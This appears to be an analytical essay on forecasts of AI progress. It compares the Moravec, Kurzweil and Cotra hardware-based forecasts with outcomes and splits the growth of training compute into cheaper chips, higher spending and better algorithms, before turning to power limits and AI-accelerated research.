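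*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) extends Kurzweil's curve with a $270 graphics card and finds that the trend still holds. On the fitted curve, the doubling time had shrunk to 0.93 years by 2023 and would keep shrinking. Computing would be about 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, compared with about ten times cheaper under ordinary exponential growth. The post argues that progress in each technology slows as it matures, so a trend fitted only to graphics processors misses the acceleration that comes when a new technology takes over.

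So far, the slower forecast has been much more accurate. AI chips' average performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2025. That matches a pace of tenfold every seven years, whereas doubling every 0.93 years would have produced a nearly eightfold rise. A former chip designer, replying to the post, found that the pace had been falling for decades. The first hundredfold gain after 1997 took six years, the next nine and the one after that eleven.

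The post's defence is that prices can fall even if chips stop improving, for example when competition cuts profit margins. Commenters cite margins of 80 to 90% on Nvidia's chips, so selling them at cost would make them five to ten times cheaper. That price cut could happen only once, and it would leave most of the thousandfold gain unexplained.

### From running a brain to training one

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked when a company could afford to train a program as powerful as a brain, whereas Moravec had asked when people could afford to run one. TAI stands for transformative AI, which she defined as AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's.

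Cotra assumed that such a model would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. That is ten times her central estimate for the brain. The total is then:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × seconds per data point × number of data points

She calls the seconds per data point the effective horizon, which is roughly how long it takes to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. The horizon could be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. With 3 × 10¹⁴ data points of 30 seconds each, training takes about 10³² FLOP.

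She considered three ranges of horizon and three other ways of relating training to biology. Epoch AI summarises her figures:

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in one human lifetime, up to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
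| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All computation in animal nervous systems during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a millionfold. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output, and better algorithms to halve the required computation every two to three years. Combining these trends with the anchors, she estimated a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100.

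A simplified version of Cotra's forecast shows which assumptions matter most. Cotra expected a billion-dollar training run in 2025 to buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor is 26 doublings above that. Hardware adds 0.4 doublings a year, spending 0.5 and algorithms about 0.4, so without the cap on spending, the forecast reaches the anchor in 2045. That date moves to 2049 if hardware improves only half as fast, and to about 2035 if algorithms become three times as efficient every year.

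Slower hardware therefore delays Cotra's date much less than Moravec's, because hardware is only one of three things that improve.

### How the forecasts turned out

Moravec's earlier hardware forecast came true ahead of time. He had predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach 10¹³ operations a second by about 2020 or 2030. By 2017, 10¹³ 16-bit operations a second cost about $920 on Nvidia's V100, counting only the chip.

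Moravec's 1998 target, 10¹⁴ operations a second for $1,000, is also close. At Morgan Stanley's estimate of $7.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's Rubin chips, $1,000 buys about 3.6 × 10¹³ 16-bit operations a second in 2026. Prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so his $1,000 is equivalent to about $2,000 now, which buys about 70% of the target at 16 bits and three times the target at 8 bits.

But ordinary processors are still far slower than Moravec's target. AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X scores about 870,000 MIPS, less than a hundredth of the speed he called for. The forecast came true through graphics processors, whose operations are much less flexible than the general-purpose instructions he had in mind. In the 1998 commentary, the engineer Dan Clemmensen suggested that specialised chips might reach the target first. Moravec agreed that they sometimes helped but thought their advantage might not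 last, because general-purpose computers usually caught up.

Memory has fallen far behind Moravec's forecast. He thought a brain-like machine needed a megabyte for every MIPS, or 100 terabytes in all, and expected that to be cheap in the 2020s too. Even before prices for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) began to rise, 100 terabytes would have cost about $1.7 million. Nvidia's B200 has about 1/12,000 of the memory that Moravec's ratio requires for its speed.

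Kurzweil was much too optimistic about hardware. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2023. In 2026, the same amount, adjusted for inflation, buys about one three-hundredth of that. If computing speed per dollar doubles every two years, his target is about 16 years away.

Cotra's hardware assumption has held up well. In October 2026, a dollar spent renting an H100 bought up to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations (FLOP). Training at 40% of peak speed would get about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, close to the 4 × 10¹⁷ she expected for 2025.

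The record on AI looks quite different:

| Forecaster | Hardware forecast | Date for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Nearly right for arithmetic, far too optimistic for memory | Robots begin to rival human intelligence by 2050 |
| Kurzweil | About 300 times too optimistic | Human-level AI in 2029 |
| Cotra | About right | Even odds of transformative AI by 2052 |

Moravec's date of 2050, from *Rise of the Robots*, was already two decades later than his date for the hardware. AI systems now write software, prove new theorems and hold conversations on almost any subject. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Most of these tasks involve software. Robots still lack a person's all-round physical skill, which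 Moravec expected to come late. He also put social interaction among the last abilities to arrive, but conversation came much sooner.

No AI has yet had an impact like the Industrial Revolution's, so Cotra's forecast could still prove right. But Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) calls a date in the 2050s no longer plausible and reports that by 2022 Cotra had moved her estimate to 2040.

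The review compares her assumptions, and those of a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, with later data from Epoch AI, and traces the error mainly to algorithms. "Effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, grew 10.7-fold a year, while the forecasters had expected about 3.6-fold. Spending and computation per dollar grew about as fast as they had expected, but algorithms became three times as efficient each year instead of improving by about 30%. With the newer figures, the forecast from Davidson's model moves from 2043 to 2030.

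Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the forecast. Her estimate relied mostly on a study of image recognition, which measured how much less computation newer programs needed to match one from 2012. Progress was faster at the frontier of AI than on that old, relatively easy task.

### Does enough hardware bring the software?

Moravec's main evidence was that a typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, even though computers became about 100,000 times more powerful. Research groups had multiplied without a matching increase in their budgets, so they used the falling price to buy more and cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year. Within a few years, computers could recognise speech and steer cars across the country.

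In the commentary, the economist Robin Hanson objected that if computer power sets the pace of AI, funders should dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. He also objected that Moravec's examples, such as chess and vision, came from fields that many researchers had avoided because they needed so much computing. Other researchers worked on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and faster computers might not help with those problems.

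Moravec answered the first objection with a simple model in which AI needs 10⁸ MIPS, a researcher's computer starts at 100 MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. With 1,000 researchers, success comes in year 20. Dismissing seven-eighths of them gives each of the rest eight times as much computing and brings the date forward to year 17. With only ten researchers it could come in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could make enough discoveries by then. Hanson replied that Moravec had left out how progress depends on the number of researchers. If large teams worked as efficiently as small ones, it would be best to stop research and hire millions of people once the hardware was cheap.

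On the second objection, Moravec agreed that AI would need terabytes of knowledge, and Hanson was right that faster computers alone wouldn't supply it. But language models later acquired much of that knowledge by training on huge amounts of text. That training takes enormous computing power, so many "knowledge" problems turned out to depend on hardware.

Moravec expected large computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, to learn from big collections of examples, and manufacturers to then copy the results into many cheaper machines. Yet he also thought nobody would use a $20 million computer to imitate one person, so he based his forecast on when a computer as powerful as a brain would cost $1,000. Copying removes that obstacle, because a company can spend a billion dollars on training if millions of customers then use the result.

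Critics of Cotra's forecast objected mostly to the biological comparisons. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that her estimates of training compute span more than 20 orders of magnitude, too wide a range to reduce uncertainty much. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method, partly because he distrusted the comparisons and partly because he expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant.

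Astral Codex Ten replies that the highest and lowest anchors largely cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the result. No completely new approach has replaced training large neural networks either. But Yudkowsky also argued that if the existing approach was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a faster one first. His conclusion that AI would come sooner has held up better than Cotra's median.

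In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms of the method but thinks the anchors can still limit the range of reasonable dates. This use suits the evolution anchor best, since it assumes that researchers would need as much computation as nature used. But a bound is useful only if it is loose enough, and Astral Codex Ten notes that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

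Yudkowsky also suspected that such forecasts reflect psychology more than evidence. He cited "Platt's law", a joke that people always predict strong AI about thirty years ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) lists forecasts by Moravec in 1988 and Kurzweil in 2001, both 22 years ahead, and one by Cotra, 32 years ahead. Moravec's own account fits the pattern less well. In 1974 he thought a programme on the scale of Apollo could build the hardware in about ten years, and in the late 1970s he expected a supercomputer to reach the target in about twenty. In 1988 he predicted an affordable machine in 32 to 42 years. His forecasts got longer partly because he gave up on a huge public programme and waited for prices to fall instead.

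## How much of AI progress comes from cheaper computing?

Cheaper chips account for about a quarter of the growth in the computation that companies use to train AI models. If better algorithms and data count too, the share drops to between a tenth and a sixth. These shares probably understate what computing contributes, because many algorithmic gains appear only in very large models. Most of the growth in computation came from higher spending, which can't keep rising at its recent pace for much longer.

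### Splitting the growth of training compute

Epoch AI's figures from November 2026 put the growth in training compute for leading language models at 5-fold a year since 2020. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Training compute equals the money spent times the computation each dollar buys, so the last two rates should multiply to the first:

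3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

Training compute doubles 2.3 times a year, while performance per dollar doubles 0.6 times a year. Cheaper chips therefore account for about 25% of the doublings in training compute, and higher spending accounts for the other 75%. Running the same chips for longer counts as spending here because the extra hours cost money.

The close match between 5 and 5.2 is partly luck, because the series cover different years. The chip series also includes some gains from 4-bit arithmetic, which is harder to use in training than in running a finished model. The hardware share would be 21% if we instead used the 41% annual improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's chips. It would be 16% at 30% a year, a common earlier estimate.

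Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. How long that takes depends on which source of growth continues:

| | Growth in training compute per year | Time for a 10,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 5-fold | about 6 years |
| Chips stop improving | 3.5-fold | about 7 years |
| Spending stops growing | 1.49-fold | about 23 years |

Losing all progress in chips seems to delay AI by less than two years, but the middle row assumes that companies would have raised their spending just as fast for a worse return. A 10,000-fold increase in computing takes about 1,000 times as much money when chips are improving and 10,000 times as much when they aren't. Without better chips, a $1 billion training run would have cost about $10 billion, and some of those runs probably wouldn't have happened.

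### Adding better algorithms and data

Effective compute, which also counts gains in efficiency from better algorithms and data, has grown faster than training compute alone.

Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 3-fold for pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text, and estimates of 3.5-fold and 10-fold for training as a whole. The 10-fold figure is a best guess from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which gives an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold.

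There are two common ways to make such an estimate:

- Choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least computation at each date, and draw a line through them. Often only a handful of models qualify. One such line implied a gain of 30,000-fold a year.
- Fit a statistical model of performance, computation and release date to many AI models at once. This usually assumes that all companies have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting one estimate for this might make growth up to nine times slower.

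Both methods need to know how much computation each model used, which companies often keep secret.

Some of the highest figures measure how quickly others can match performance that a leading model has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds a median of 16-fold a year across performance levels and a weighted average of 60-fold. Its forecast for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2- to 200-fold. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, so these figures are less informative about the best models.

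With fivefold growth in training compute, the sources of growth in effective compute divide up as follows:

| Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Share from cheaper chips | Share from spending | Share from algorithms and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 17% | 53% | 30% |
| 3-fold | 15% | 45% | 41% |
| 10-fold | 10% | 31% | 59% |

Epoch AI doubts that new algorithms alone could explain a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs don't differ that much. Better training data may explain much of the gain, because developers now filter their text heavily and use other models to write some of it.

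Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can also save a lot of computation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of BERT, the model it learned from, with only 3% as much training compute. But someone had to train BERT first, so part of the apparent saving from better data is computation already used to train another model.

### Improvements that pay off only at scale

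The table above treats chips and algorithms as separate, which they aren't. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation the models needed to reach the same score.

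Most improvements cut computation by less than half. Multiplying their separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total, but together they gave only a 7.9-fold gain because their effects partly overlapped. Even with published estimates for changes the group didn't test, the total for small models stayed below 100-fold.

The researchers then compared two designs at several sizes. The LSTM, the standard design before 2017, reads text one word at a time. The Transformer, which replaced it and underlies today's language models, can process a whole passage at once during training. To match a weak Transformer, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation, and to match a stronger one it needed 29 times as much. Extending this trend to the scale of 2023 gives:

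| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7-fold |
| All the smaller improvements | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,400-fold |

The first two gains grow with scale, and they account for 88% of the total, measured in doublings. For tiny models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP each, algorithms may have improved just 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware that doubles every two years. If so, nearly two-thirds of the algorithmic doublings at the frontier appeared only because companies bought much more computation.

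The 2023 estimate extrapolates a long way, from LSTM experiments that stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP to about 10²² FLOP. The first two rows still account for most of the gain if the measured difference between the two trends is a quarter larger or smaller, but the trends might also bend between those two scales. The total is also about six times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain it was meant to explain.

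If gains do depend on scale, many published rates are hard to interpret. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, assumes in its main estimate that an improvement saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues show how this can mislead, using the example of a series of ever-larger models that all use the same variant of the Transformer. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as the models get larger. But they are always about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so their algorithms haven't improved.

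### Why the same performance gets cheaper to buy

Hardware accounts for a similar share of the fall in the price of using a finished model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated what it cost to run AI models through standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model read and wrote by the lowest price available at the time. Among models that offered the best value when they appeared, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics.

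To separate the causes, they used open-weight models, which any company can download and run. Competition should keep the price of these close to the cost of running them. If prices for all models fall faster than prices for open ones, the difference probably comes from shrinking profits. Gundlach and colleagues then divided the fall for open models by the fall in hardware costs and credited the remainder to algorithms:

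| Cause | Science questions: yearly factor | Share of doublings | Mathematics: yearly factor | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 21% | 1.4 | 15% |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 70% | 3.3 | 48% |
| More competition | 1.2 | 9% | 2.5 | 37% |
| Total | 5.3 | | 11.7 | |

The hardware factor is based on costs falling by 30% a year. But the title of the Epoch AI estimate cited for it gives a 30% gain in performance per dollar, which means costs fall by only 23%. Using that figure lowers the hardware shares to 16% and 11%. Using Epoch AI's newer estimate, a 49% gain in performance per dollar, raises them to 24% and 16%.

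The figure for algorithms is less certain. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, not just the best-value ones, prices on the science test fell only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than the fall in hardware costs alone. The threefold gain therefore applies to the best-value models rather than to typical ones.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the most capable model of the day has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the test. Newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. If each token costs a tenth as much but a slightly better answer takes 100 times as many, that answer costs ten times as much. On the science test, about half of the progress among the best-value models coincided with higher spending per run.

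### Task lengths and chip prices

The length of task that AI models can complete is growing much faster than chips are getting cheaper. In a November 2026 study, METR found that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. The time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Chip performance per dollar takes 1.7 years to double, and the time horizon doubles nearly six times in that period.

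While the time horizon doubles, training compute grows by about 60% and performance per dollar by about 13%. Cheaper chips alone can't explain such a fast doubling. But a doubling of task length isn't a fixed amount of progress, so we can't conclude that cheaper chips explain only a sixth of that pace.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models to measure how difficulty rises with task length. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

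The doubling time seems fairly reliable. The blogger ErnestScribbler, in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), allowed for errors in the measured human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

It is also unclear how well the tests represent real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths inside OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation of METR's trend, both at an 80% success rate. The extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, while the companies' own data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Such a large gap must partly reflect differences in how people choose and score tasks, but it is a good reason not to treat the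 time horizon as a general measure of ability.

The recent speed-up in AI progress doesn't match the trend in computing either. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Yet Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

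Reinforcement learning probably explains more of the speed-up. In this method, a model tries many solutions, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. It works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

### How long can spending keep growing?

The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour per H100, using all of that capacity for 100 days would cost about $10 billion. If that cost rose 3.5-fold a year, it would be more than $400 billion three years later. That would exceed 1% of annual US GDP, the level at which Cotra's forecast assumed spending would stop growing faster than the economy.

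Revenue can pay for some of this growth. Better models attract more customers, whose payments buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening. Investors can cover the difference for a while, but after that, sales would also have to grow 3.5-fold a year.

The supply of chips is a tighter limit. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so the share of the world's new chips that the largest runs need doubles every year. At that rate, a share of 1% this year would reach 100% in less than seven years.

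Companies have some room to enlarge training runs by diverting computing from other work. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other development. Moving all of it to a single run would allow a tenfold increase, but growth at the current rate would use that up in less than a year and a half, and no chips would be left for experiments.

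Electricity demand depends on how fast chips become more efficient. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency by 40%, a run of the same length needs about 3.6 times as much power each year. The largest data centres are approaching one gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. Starting from one gigawatt, three years of such growth would raise the power needed for a single run to about 46 gigawatts. Spreading the same work over a longer run requires less power, but a model that takes a year to train may be out of date when it is finished.

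A new gigawatt-scale data centre also takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and a slow grid connection or local opposition can add to that. Fivefold annual growth multiplies training compute by 25 in two years, so to sustain it, companies must already be building the sites for runs that large. The known plans are smaller. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about 2.5 times as much as Colossus 2 has now, which is growth of about 2.2-fold a year.

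Developers can combine several sites for one training run, and some plans may not be public. Epoch AI expects the current trends to continue through 2030, but its own figures for chip sales and data centres suggest that growth in training compute will slow before then, probably to about 2.5-fold a year. In that case, a 10,000-fold increase would take ten years instead of six, and cheaper chips would account for 44% of the growth instead of 25%.

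### What happens to AI if computing grows more slowly?

That depends on how closely algorithmic progress follows computing. Suppose that algorithms and data now add a threefold gain each year. If that gain would continue whatever happened to computing, a slowdown would affect only part of AI progress. If every doubling of training compute brings a fixed number of doublings in efficiency, both slow down together. Measured in doublings of effective compute, progress compared with its present rate would be:

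| Growth in training compute | Algorithms unaffected | Algorithms fully dependent on computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year (the rate of chip sales) | 74% | 57% |
| 1.49-fold a year (no growth in spending) | 55% | 25% |

Scaling experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support the right-hand column. The researchers add that a shortage of computing would also make good ideas harder to recognise, because an improvement that matters greatly in a large model can make little difference in a small one.

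*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) suggests that algorithmic progress depends less on large amounts of computation. It lists 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computation the original researchers needed for each. About half would have been possible using either no more computation than it took to train GPT-2 or no more than eight H100s. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could do in little more than a day.

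These estimates are low because published papers rarely count failed attempts or the larger tests that come later. Among improvements that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount needed also grew 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a typical improvement in this group would need 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Transformer took little computing to invent, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage over the LSTM was 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and several times larger by 2023. With less computing, researchers might still have invented it but would have gained much less from it, so the truth is probably between the two columns.

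One predicted slowdown in AI progress hasn't arrived. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that AI companies said in early 2025 that they could keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same rate for only one or two more years before running short of computing. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027 for the same reason. In November 2026, time horizons were still growing tenfold a year.

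### AI that speeds up AI research

AI could make up for slower growth in computing by improving its own algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a loop. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, the model makes research more productive, and the research produces better algorithms. Progress speeds up by itself, without more people or chips, if:

return to research × response of research to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithms > 1

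Each term is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The return to research, for example, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. If research effort triples every year and efficiency also triples, the return is 1. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, the return is 2.1. So uncertainty about algorithmic progress carries over to this question.

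Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated that for AI progress to keep accelerating without outside help, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Reports from AI engineers suggest the actual figure has been about 9% since the first coding agents appeared. On this estimate, AI is speeding up research, but not enough to meet that condition. The effect seems to be growing, and the researchers don't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

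The most direct evidence is METR's assessment of progress inside Anthropic, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase.

Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

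AI also helps with chips, though the known gains are small. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and test changes to code, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips. AlphaEvolve also sped up one part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues expect many gains to run out this way. AI helps most where it can test a change quickly, as with the low-level programs that run on AI chips. But if such a program already runs a chip at 50% of its peak speed, it can get at most twice as fast. After that, progress depends on parts of the work that AI has improved less, much as Amdahl's law limits the speedup from adding cores to a computer.

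Better chip designs also take longer to have an effect than better software. Manufacturers have to produce the new chips and customers have to install them, while a company can use a faster training program the day it is ready.

Experiments may be the hardest part of AI research to speed up. A company can run thousands of AI researchers at once, but it needs chips to run them and more chips to test their ideas. If testing limits research, cheaper computing will matter more as AI takes over the other work. Cunningham and colleagues cite one inconclusive attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing.
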